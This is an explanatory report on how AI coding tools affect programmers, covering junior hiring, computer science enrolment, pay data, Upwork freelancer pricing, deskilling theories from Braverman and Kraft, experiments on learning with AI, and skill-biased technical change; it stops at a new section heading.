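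Hiring fewer young programmers could lead to a shortage of experienced engineers, depending mainly on how good AI becomes at senior work. People who didn't get a first job in 2024 would have become experienced engineers around 2030. If agents can design and check large systems by then, firms will need fewer such engineers and will have lost little by not training them. Otherwise, firms will be competing for a smaller pool of experienced engineers because they trained fewer beginners.

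### Fewer students are choosing computing

Students have already reacted by turning away from computer science, which until recently was one of the fastest-growing subjects. Business Standard (2026), in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, reports figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18 per cent among undergraduates and 27 per cent among graduate students.

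Press reports link the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the figures don't show why it happened. Graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on foreign students, so visa rules may explain part of the drop there. Enrolment includes students in every year of their course, so for the total to fall by 12 per cent in a single year, the number of new students must have fallen by much more than 12 per cent, or many existing students must have left or changed subject.

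The smaller 2026 intake has little immediate effect on the job market, because most of the students who would have started then would have graduated around 2030. Even then, it may not restore the old balance between jobs and graduates. If there used to be one junior job for each graduate, and jobs fell by 40 per cent while graduates fell by 18 per cent, there would be about 73 jobs for every 100 graduates. That assumes every employer cuts as deeply as the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, which is probably too pessimistic.

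Students choose a subject based on the current job market but don't start work until four years later. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman showed that this delay had produced repeated cycles of shortage and surplus among American engineers. If demand for programmers recovers before 2030, employers will find fewer new graduates than they are used to, and fewer people with a few years' experience. They would then have to pay more for juniors or train people from other fields.

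## Has programmers' pay fallen?

The pay of salaried American programmers has not clearly fallen. It has risen slightly faster than prices since 2022, and employers have cut back on hiring beginners instead. Freelancers agree a new price for each job, so competition can lower their pay sooner. There are signs of this on the freelance site Upwork, but the evidence is stronger for translators and writers than for programmers.

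### Salaries after inflation

The table shows median weekly earnings of full-time employees, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series for computer and mathematical occupations and its companion series for computer programmers. The inflation-adjusted figures are approximate and use annual averages of the consumer price index for wage earners, published by the Social Security Administration.

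| Year | All computing occupations | In 2025 prices | Computer programmers | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,660 | $1,970 | $1,734 | $2,060 |
| 2022 | $1,789 | $1,960 | $1,772 | $1,940 |
| 2023 | $1,890 | $1,990 | $1,889 | $1,990 |
| 2024 | $1,921 | $1,970 | $1,836 | $1,880 |
| 2025 | $2,015 | $2,015 | $2,043 | $2,043 |

Between 2022 and 2025, real pay rose by nearly 3 per cent in computing as a whole and by about 5 per cent for computer programmers. The programmers' figure is unreliable, probably because the survey covers so few of them. Before adjusting for inflation, their pay fell by 3 per cent in 2024 and rose by 11 per cent in 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, their real pay fell slightly.

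Pay in computing looks weaker over a longer period, since the 2025 median bought only about 1 per cent more than the 2019 median. But real pay fell between 2019 and 2022, when prices rose faster than pay, and most of that fall came before ChatGPT was released. Since 2022, real pay has grown by about 0.9 per cent a year, compared with 0.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. Computing still pays about two-thirds more than the $1,204 a week that the median full-time worker earned in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

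A separate official survey of employers put software developers' median salary at $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The previous year's figure was $133,080, according to *Software Developers salary* (2026), a web page that reproduces that year's results. The median therefore rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as inflation. The threshold for the best-paid tenth rose by only 1.5 per cent, so these figures don't show top developers' pay growing faster than other developers' pay.

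Advertised salaries should react sooner, because they are offers to new hires. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) shows that they rose by 2.1 per cent for software jobs in the year to December 2025, in line with all jobs. By June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, advertised pay across all jobs was rising by 2.4 per cent a year while prices rose by 3.5 per cent. If advertised software salaries were still keeping pace with the rest, they were falling by about 1 per cent a year in real terms, the same as across all jobs.

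Figures from the pay-data company Payscale are much more positive. It found that wages in the technology industry were growing at an average annual rate of 6.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, faster than in any other industry (CIO Dive, 2026). Payscale used its own data on about 36,000 jobs, and technology workers aren't the same group as programmers. Ruth Thomas, its chief compensation strategist, also said that a few specialised jobs were driving up the average, and that companies may be automating junior roles while rewarding experienced staff. Losing lower-paid junior jobs could raise the average even if nobody's pay went up, so some of the 6.9 per cent may not reflect pay rises.

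### How an average can rise without a pay rise

Suppose a team has six senior programmers on $160,000 and four juniors on $80,000. Their average salary is $128,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises 9 per cent to $140,000, although nobody got a raise and the company's total spending on salaries fell by an eighth. This is a composition effect, in which an average changes because the members of the group have changed.

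The effect is smaller across a whole occupation. If a tenth of programmers are juniors who earn half as much as the rest, and the number of juniors falls by a fifth, average pay rises by about 1 per cent. A rise of that size could account for perhaps a third of the real increase in computing pay since 2022.

Changes in job titles can lower the pay figures. Someone earning $115,000 makes more than the median computer programmer ($100,390) but less than the median software developer. If the employer changes that person's title from programmer to developer, median pay tends to fall in both occupations.

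*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares advertised salaries at firms that were more and less exposed to coding agents, before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0 in autumn 2025. The more exposed firms cut their demand for labour, but their average advertised salary grew faster. After allowing for industry and other differences, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another raised its average advertised salary by about 1 per cent more over the next two to four months. This is good evidence against a collapse in pay offers, but weaker evidence that anyone was offered more, because the average would also rise if those firms stopped advertising junior posts. The jobs are changing too. More than 47 per cent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

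### What payroll records show about pay

Researchers can use payroll records to follow the same people over time, which removes much of the composition effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared inflation-adjusted base salaries in the ADP records behind their finding on young workers. Base pay changed in much the same way regardless of workers' age or exposure to AI.

They found that base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs for both young and older workers who stayed with the same employer. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious link with exposure, while for older recruits it rose modestly faster in more exposed jobs. All these differences were small compared with the gap of roughly 20 percentage points in young people's employment.

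Young software developers were a slight exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the gap had narrowed by 2026. This may be the composition effect again, if employers cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits.

The main weakness is that base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which are largest in some of the jobs most exposed to AI. If a senior engineer gets $160,000 in salary, $20,000 in bonus and $60,000 in shares, and the employer halves the shares, total pay falls by an eighth but the ADP figures don't change. The household survey counts overtime and commissions that people usually receive, but share grants are hard to capture in a question about weekly earnings. Both sources could therefore have missed pay cuts at large technology companies, where shares can be a large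 part of pay. The ADP study does cover starting salaries, so it is less likely to have missed a cut in those, at least among the larger firms that ADP mostly serves.

### Why employers cut hiring before pay

A company that wants to spend 5 per cent less on 100 programmers could cut everyone's salary by 5 per cent, but all 100 would resent it, and the best would find it easiest to leave. If ten programmers leave in a normal year, the company can instead replace only five of them. This saves about the same amount without cutting anyone's pay, but five applicants who would have been hired are not.

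Employers are reluctant to offer recruits much less than existing staff get for the same work, so starting salaries also adjust slowly. Employers can cut pay less visibly by giving raises below inflation. When prices rise by 3.5 per cent, a 2 per cent raise is a real cut of about 1.5 per cent. Economists call pay that adjusts slowly "sticky", and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest sticky pay as one explanation for their results.

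Another possible explanation draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. When a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so pay can rise even as employment falls. When the machine takes over the expert parts, more people can do what is left, and pay tends to fall. AI may be doing both to programmers, with little net effect on pay so far. These offsetting effects could last, whereas if salaries are just slow to adjust, several more years of weak hiring should eventually pull them down.

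### Cheaper freelancers on Upwork

Freelancers have no salary to protect them from a fall in demand. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied whether clients on Upwork now care less about a freelancer's record and more about price. Economists call this commoditisation, because buyers treat workers like interchangeable goods. The data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

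Siddiq and Zhang divided what a client can see about a freelancer into four parts: self-description, credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers that a statistical model could use. For each quarter, they predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win.

To measure what each part contributed, they made the prediction with all 16 combinations of the four parts. If adding a freelancer's reputation raises the predicted number of contracts, reputation is credited with the increase. A part's Shapley value is the average of the changes from adding it, weighted so that each part is treated equally. They used difference-in-differences to see whether these values changed more after ChatGPT's release in the job categories most exposed to AI. The table compares the most exposed category, translation,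 with unexposed categories.

| Change relative to unexposed work | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of the freelancer's record (first three parts) | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The fall in the importance of a freelancer's record may not mean that clients now give it less weight. A Shapley value is positive when a piece of information raises the prediction for a particular person and negative when it lowers it, which isn't quite the same as how much weight clients give that information. Once demand for translators fell, the word "translator" in a profile would have started to predict fewer contracts. The importance of self-description would then fall even if clients chose between translators exactly as before. As Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge, the four changes have to add up to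 roughly the fall in contracts. The rise in the importance of price is more informative because it goes against that fall, but it is small.

Two further tests bear more directly on pay. Freelancers with strong records used to win more contracts than those with weak ones, and this advantage shrank by 6.2 per cent more in the most exposed work, or 10.3 per cent more in the final year. Demand also shifted from more expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, by 3.2 per cent over the whole period, which could easily be chance, and by 7.9 per cent in the final year.

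The shift to cheaper freelancers is the best evidence for a race to the bottom in this market, but it isn't conclusive. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. About 12 per cent of the shuffles produced a price shift at least as large as the real one in the final year. Only 0.5 per cent produced both a shift that large and the shrinking advantage of a strong record, so the combined pattern is harder to dismiss as chance.

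The study also doesn't show that freelancers cut their rates. Its rates and most of its profile text come from the site as it appeared in March 2026, and it can't include people who had closed their accounts. Where the records include the hourly rate a client actually paid, each freelancer's rate changed fairly little over time. Freelancers in exposed work seem to have lost contracts more than they cut their rates, though the shift in demand gives them a reason to cut them.

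### Does this apply to programming?

The Upwork study can't show whether programmers' pay has fallen, because it has no separate estimate for programmers and its exposure scores put most of them close to the unexposed comparison group. Full-stack, back-end and mobile development score 0.053 on a scale where translation scores 0.8. Web development scores 0.308, and the highest programming score is 0.433, for a small category of scripts and utilities. The method assumes that effects are proportional to exposure, which implies that a freelancer's record became about 3 per cent less important in web development and half a per cent less important in full-stack work, but nobody tested either figure.

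The scores are low because Siddiq and Zhang count only tasks that a language model could speed up at least twofold on its own, without other software built around it. This leaves out coding agents, which are language models with such software around them. The broader version of the same scores, which the ADP study uses, puts nearly all coders in the most exposed group. If programming on Upwork has been heavily affected, treating it as almost unexposed probably makes the estimated effects too small.

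Older studies cover coding, but only in the period before agents. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study that found postings for software and web development fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT's release, relative to work that needs more manual skill. Writing jobs fell by 30 per cent. The study, which *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) attributes to Demirci and colleagues, is probably the best early estimate of demand for freelance coding, but it doesn't measure what freelancers earned.

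Another study in the same review found that web developers completed more tasks after ChatGPT's release and earned more on average. Both results could be true if clients stopped posting small jobs that a chatbot could do, while freelancers used it to complete more of the larger ones. Experience also seems to have mattered. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research by Teutloff and colleagues on work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, where demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

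The pattern in writing is the opposite. Hui, Reshef and Zhou's *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings, reports that copyeditors, proofreaders and similar freelancers won 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less in the first months after ChatGPT's release. That implies about 3 per cent less per contract, and the most successful freelancers lost the most. A chatbot could bring a weak writer's copy close to a good writer's. It apparently did less to make a novice's machine-learning code as good as an expert's, although today's agents may have changed that.

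More recent evidence on freelance coding comes mainly from companies with a stake in the findings. In June 2025, Upwork's data showed less demand for repetitive coding, while clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a November report by OpenAI and Upwork, did not find that clients simply stop buying the kinds of work people do with ChatGPT. Upwork postings still lean towards technical implementation, and fixed-price projects related to AI have budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects of the same type. But the report suggests that clients may be paying for broader projects, in which case freelancers may not be earning more per hour.

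### The crowding argument from Beijing

AI could also lower pay if it takes over part of the work in an occupation while the number of qualified people keeps growing, because more of them would compete for the work that is left. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* that this has happened in Beijing. In their account, AI has made skilled tasks easier while educated workers keep moving into the same districts, so education raises pay less than it used to.

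Researchers used 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and calculated each neighbourhood's exposure to AI from the jobs advertised there in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed neighbourhoods. The estimated fall was 17.5 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

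The estimate has some support, because when the researchers shuffled exposure among neighbourhoods 500 times, only two shuffles gave a more extreme result. But this test can't separate AI from anything else that affected the same neighbourhoods, and China's crackdown on technology companies began in 2021. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked that year, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers adjusted for the crackdown using each neighbourhood's share of technology jobs, and found no significant difference in pay trends between more and less exposed neighbourhoods before 2022. But they had only two earlier years to compare, so the margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference as large as the estimated effect. A second method, based on each neighbourhood's mix of industries, failed its check for earlier trends.

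Another problem is that the study averages advertised pay across a neighbourhood and doesn't follow people or particular jobs. If a company there stopped advertising its best-paid posts, the average would fall even if no job's pay had changed.

The evidence for crowding is weaker still. The education data record the qualifications employers asked for, so they measure demand for educated workers, not the supply of them. An advertisement with no requirement counts as zero years of schooling, so the average can rise just because more employers state one. Pay was lower where high exposure coincided with a competitive job market, but that is a correlation. A test of whether crowding worsened the effect of ChatGPT found no statistically significant result (p = 0.436), and neither did the same test for education (p = 0.178). Some of the simpler estimates are also hard to believe. One implies that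 raising a neighbourhood's average education requirement by one standard deviation multiplies its pay by more than five.

Crowding is still a plausible cause of lower pay, and programmers could be vulnerable to it if training takes years and demand weakens suddenly. The Beijing study covers all occupations together and doesn't establish that crowding has happened, even in Beijing. In the United States, the fall in computer science enrolment should reduce crowding from about 2030.

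### How far the pay link holds

For American employees, the fourth link of the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis has held for the hiring of juniors but not for pay. Coder employment has grown by about 1 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, according to Crane and Soto's figures, and real pay in computing has grown slightly more slowly. Programmers' combined real earnings are therefore growing by roughly 2 per cent a year, much more slowly than before ChatGPT.

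The weak hiring doesn't necessarily support the hypothesis either, because it requires falling software prices, and those prices were rising in early 2026. A simpler explanation is that senior programmers using AI have taken over some of the juniors' work.

The freelance market fits the hypothesis better. Clients seem to be choosing cheaper freelancers for work that AI does well, and this shift has grown over time. There is reasonable evidence that simple programming jobs became scarcer, but not that programmers' hourly earnings fell. Freelancers who rely on small, clearly specified coding jobs are probably the most at risk, because a client can now give the same specification to an AI agent.

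## Are programmers losing skill?

Programming jobs do not seem to need less skill than they did before AI. The greater worry is that people who let AI do an unfamiliar task for them usually learn less from it, although those who ask for explanations may learn as much as people who work without AI. There is little evidence on whether experienced programmers are losing skills they already had.

### Braverman's thesis

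The best-known theory of how jobs lose skill comes from Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate conception (working out what to do and how) from execution (doing it). People who only execute need less training, so they are cheaper to employ and easier to replace. Managers also gain control, because only they understand the whole process.

Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* traces the economic part of this argument to the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage. An employer who gives one person a whole job has to pay for the skill its hardest part requires, even while that person does the easy parts. Suppose a programmer on $900 a day takes two days to design a feature and three to code it, at a cost of $4,500. If a coder on $400 a day can write it from the finished design in three days, the cost falls to $3,000, and three-fifths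 of the work has become a less skilled job. The American engineer Frederick Taylor turned this idea into a system of management, and wrote in 1903 that the system would reach its full potential only when "men of smaller caliber and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

Braverman wrote that managers achieved this control only unevenly, and that new methods also created new skilled work.

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied the thesis to programmers in his 1977 book *Programmers and Managers*. According to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*, Kraft believed that employers were breaking programming into simple, standard pieces so that machines could eventually do it. A few programmers advised managers, while most carried out tasks that others had assigned. He saw structured programming, which restricts programmers to a few standard ways of ordering instructions, as the software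 manager's version of the conveyor belt.

### What Kraft got wrong

In *A book review* (1978), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence. He could not believe that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with cheaper beginners when competent people were so scarce. He thought machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming and left the harder parts. Customers also wanted more ambitious software, so the profession as a whole needed more skill than before. Dijkstra was not a neutral judge, because he had championed structured programming himself, but later events mostly support him.

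The designers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, expected scientists to plan each calculation and low-status "coders", nearly all of them women, to translate the plan for the machine. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes how this division broke down. The coders often had to rework the mathematics to finish a program, and some scientists eventually left the whole job to them. Later, the programming languages FORTRAN and COBOL were supposed to make skilled programmers unnecessary. Instead, they removed tedious work and left programmers more time for design and analysis, which raised their status. The industry analyst Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half the hours in a programming project, and a better language could do little to shorten that work.

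Managers also had less power than the thesis assumes. Ensmenger and Aspray report that programmers in the 1960s could easily find another job, and that annual staff turnover was nearly 25 per cent. They think Kraft mistook managers' hopes for reality. General Electric, for example, claimed that its G-WIZ compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, would let managers do their own programming.

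*The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a Communications of the ACM retrospective on Kraft's predictions, points out that software kept getting more complex and that maintaining it remained hard to control. It also cites the disappearance of structured programming as evidence against him, but this is less convincing because most programmers now follow its rules without naming them.

### Does AI revive the thesis?

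AI could weaken both of these objections. ENIAC's coders had to think about the design because nobody could write complete instructions in advance, but an AI agent can now do some of that thinking. Programmers could resist their managers because employers were desperate to hire them, but employers are less desperate now.

Some programmers already describe the kind of control that Braverman had in mind. Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* discusses a New York Times report in which three Amazon engineers said that their managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Some compared their jobs to warehouse work. A complicated project used to take a month or two, during which nobody could really monitor the programmer. With AI the work is faster and easier to track, so there is less time to think. The Times also reported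 that other Amazon programmers welcome the change. Many of the developers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI, so the tools themselves seem popular, though people who like them may still dislike the targets that come with them.

The Amazon accounts come from only three engineers, but there are similar reports from elsewhere. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of one American technology company. After adopting AI, employees took on more tasks, worked faster and put in longer hours, although the company had not required anyone to use it. Some sent requests to the AI during lunch. The analytics company Multitudes followed more than 500 developers, who made 19.6 per cent more commits outside their normal hours and merged 27.2 per cent more pull requests. Its report doesn't establish that AI was the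 cause, and since total output rose too, the share of work done out of hours may not have grown.

Some coders also worry about status and responsibility. *Will AI replace coders* (Vredenburgh and Wong, 2026) reports interviews in which coders feared becoming "babysitters" who only approve what AI produces. Even those who were enthusiastic about AI and controlled their own schedules worried that colleagues would stop seeing them as experts. They also found it hard to take responsibility for work they had not written and did not fully understand.

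Work can become faster and less satisfying without becoming less skilled. Reviewing an agent's code to a strict deadline can still demand a lot of expertise, although Braverman expected tighter control and lower skill to go together.

Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot cut junior hiring and became choosier about the experienced engineers they recruited. This is evidence against the thesis that AI has made programming a low-skill job, because employers should then be replacing experienced programmers with cheaper beginners. Freelance clients may also be paying for broader projects, according to OpenAI and Upwork. Both findings fit the idea that programmers now combine coding with design and review, but neither shows how programmers spend their time.

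*Programming by Chat* (2026) comes closer to doing that. It analyses 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant in their code editor. The developers often left the assistant to find the cause of a fault, explain the code and check the result. When something failed, many just told the assistant that it still wasn't working. They still described the problem, clarified what they wanted and made the final judgement. Finding faults is skilled work, so part of the job did become less skilled in these sessions. But the programmers still decided what the software should do, which is conception in Braverman's sense.

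### An experiment on learning with AI

Programmers may still fail to develop the skills their jobs require. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that helps a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website.

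Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without using AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, participants took about 23 minutes with the AI assistant and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but a gap of either size is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). People without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

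The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical AI user. Fixing those errors probably taught people how Trio works. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so spending more time on the code didn't seem to help on its own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

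| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
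| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning, but the groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those curious enough to ask for an explanation might have learned more anyway.

The experiment covers one hour with a chatbot and one unfamiliar package, Trio. Participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards and were told to work as fast as they could. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chatbot did, because agents require even less from the user. The result concerns skills that people failed to acquire, so it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had.

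### Students and longer studies

Experiments with students show a similar gap between finishing a task and learning from it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short exercises in C. Students who used ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the exercises, compared with 69 per cent for those who used web search without AI. Two days later, the ChatGPT group could answer only 39 per cent of the questions about the work, compared with 52 per cent for the web search group. The gap was almost as large immediately after the exercises, so forgetting over the two days explains little of it. Some questions were about details of the code that students had submitted, which favoured those who had written it themselves, so the test measured memory of the work as well as programming skill.

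The effect over whole courses is less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. On average, students who had used AI did slightly better in exams, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.47 better. In three of the studies, students could still use AI in the exam, so their scores measure what they can do with the tool rather than what they have learned. Results differed significantly between exams that allowed AI and exams that did not.

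How people use AI may explain much of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on learning in general, including two recent ones with opposite results. In one, with 211 participants, people given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without AI, with the gains mostly among those who asked for explanations. In the other, with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. The tool's design also matters. In a trial with about a thousand school students learning mathematics, an ordinary chatbot lowered their marks in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skill across the population.

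*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers the most programmers of any study here and is one of the longest, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce, in which users solve more problems at the first attempt, with fewer tries and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who fitted this pattern more closely improved more slowly. Those who fitted it one standard deviation more closely gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of roughly 300.

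Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, users who shifted more towards the pattern tended to have higher team scores there, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055). He suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. But a programmer who solves problems at the first attempt may just be good at them. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so ratings there may partly reflect AI use.

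None of these studies measures whether experienced programmers get worse. Yao cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of bowel examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. He also cites a more encouraging study, in which call-centre staff worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. In a survey described in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of programmers named loss of skill as a problem, and the same share said that AI had significantly helped them learn.

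### Is there always harder work to move up to?

Programmers were debating this long before AI could write whole programs. In 2013, the writer Nicholas Carr published an essay in The Atlantic on how automation erodes human skill. Vivek Haldar, a programmer at Google, responded that his code editor had become so helpful, restructuring code automatically and pointing out poor design, that he sometimes felt like its operator. In *Is software de-skilling programmers?*, Carr took this as a sign that deskilling had reached the people who write software.

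Several readers replied that better tools free programmers for harder problems. Carr agreed that this is often true of automation, but objected that software might eventually take over analysis and judgement too, leaving people to enter data and watch the machine. He also argued that beginners may need the simple tasks that experts may regard as drudgery in order to become experts themselves.

In *Automating software engineering*, Haldar answered that in software "there is always a higher level to climb to". For example, programmers used to build every website's standard functions by hand, until ready-made frameworks took over the repetitive parts and freed them for other work. But he thought moving up took foresight and determination, and that programmers who didn't move up would be left behind.

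He accepted Carr's point about beginners. Each layer of software hides the one below it, but never completely. In many programming languages, a whole number stored in 32 bits can't go above 2,147,483,647, and adding one can turn it into a large negative number. Someone who has never thought about how computers store numbers will struggle to see why the program failed.

Haldar's optimism fitted the next decade, when programming jobs multiplied. But higher-level work doesn't have to go to people, which weakens his argument. A web framework could supply standard functions but couldn't decide what a hotel's guests needed. Agents can already solve many problems without a clear specification, so they may learn each new level of work faster than programmers can move up to it. Carr's worry that people will run out of higher tasks is therefore more serious than it was in 2013. It has not come true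 yet, since Anthropic still finds that its models are much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

### Can people review code they couldn't write?

The immediate problem is that programmers now review a great deal of AI-written code, but they used to learn how to review code by writing and repairing their own. Suppose an agent changes how the booking site counts the nights in a stay, and its tests pass. A programmer who once spent an afternoon on a fault caused by the clocks going forward will probably check for it, but one who has always left such faults to an assistant may not. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in this skill of spotting faults. *Programming by Chat* adds that if the same assistant writes, explains and checks the code, there may be no independent check to catch its mistakes.

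Programmers have more reason to understand code written by an agent than code produced by a compiler. A compiler follows exact rules, so programmers can usually trust its output without reading it. An agent has to interpret a request that may be ambiguous, and it can produce working code for the wrong request. This difference weakens the argument that programmers can safely lose skills because they have given up old ones before without harm. Few of them now manage a computer's memory by hand, for example.

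The skills that matter may still change. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that working well with AI was a separate skill, which seniority didn't reliably predict. One participant's company already judges job candidates partly on how well they instruct AI. The study also found that people could understand code they hadn't written if it followed conventions they knew. Tools could therefore mark the parts of a change that depart from those conventions, so that reviewers read them most carefully. Reviewers would have less to read but would still need the skill to judge the unusual parts.

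Better automatic checking could eventually make this skill less important too. Until then, companies need some people who can find faults that both the agent and its automatic reviewer miss. Maintaining that ability may take little time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who learned most took two and a half to four and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But programmers whose managers keep raising output goals may find even those extra minutes hard to justify. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* recommends that companies explicitly teach new staff how to instruct AI and verify its work, instead of assuming they will learn this on the job.

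## Is this skill-biased technical change?

Automating programming is only partly a case of skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Economists have long used the idea to explain why computers benefited people with degrees. AI coding tools seem to favour experienced programmers over beginners, but the work these tools take over is also skilled and well paid, which doesn't fit the original theory. Later theories, which look at the separate tasks within a job, fit programming better.

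### Supply and demand for skill

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, set out to explain why the pay advantage of American college graduates shrank in the 1970s and then grew sharply. Among workers with up to five years' experience, graduates earned 1.61 times as much as people who had only finished high school in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. Katz and Murphy treated the two groups as two ingredients of production:

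log(skilled wage ÷ unskilled wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log(skilled workers ÷ unskilled workers)]

D is the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between these two groups. The pay gap widens when demand for skill grows faster than its supply, and it widens less when the two groups are easier to substitute for each other.

Suppose graduates earn $1.50 for every dollar that other workers earn. Relative demand for graduates then rises by 20 per cent and their relative supply by 10 per cent. If σ is 1.41, their relative pay rises by about 6 per cent, to $1.60. If σ is 4, it rises by only 2 per cent.

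Katz and Murphy estimated the figure of 1.41 for American college and high-school workers. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5 per cent a year between 1963 and 1987, which on its own would have cut their relative pay by about 3 per cent a year. Steadily growing demand offset this. Graduates' pay advantage shrank in the 1970s because supply grew unusually fast, and widened in the 1980s because supply growth slowed. Most of the growth in demand occurred within narrowly defined industries and occupations, and Katz and Murphy thought this probably reflected new technology.

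The weak point is D, which nobody can observe directly. Katz and Murphy inferred it from wages and the number of workers, and the shifts they could measure between industries and occupations explained only about a third of it. Much of the rest is attributed to technology. Katz and Murphy were also sceptical of any estimate of σ based on 25 years of data.

In 2002, the economists David Card and John DiNardo objected that the timing was wrong. American wage inequality rose most in the early 1980s, when few people had a computer at work, and stabilised in the 1990s, although computers kept improving. The theory also failed to explain changes in the pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups. Card and DiNardo thought the falling real value of the minimum wage better explained much of the early rise. Katz and Murphy's model fits worst in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which supports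 the objection.

AI has a similar timing problem, because technical hiring began to fall before businesses could buy GitHub Copilot.

### From skills to tasks

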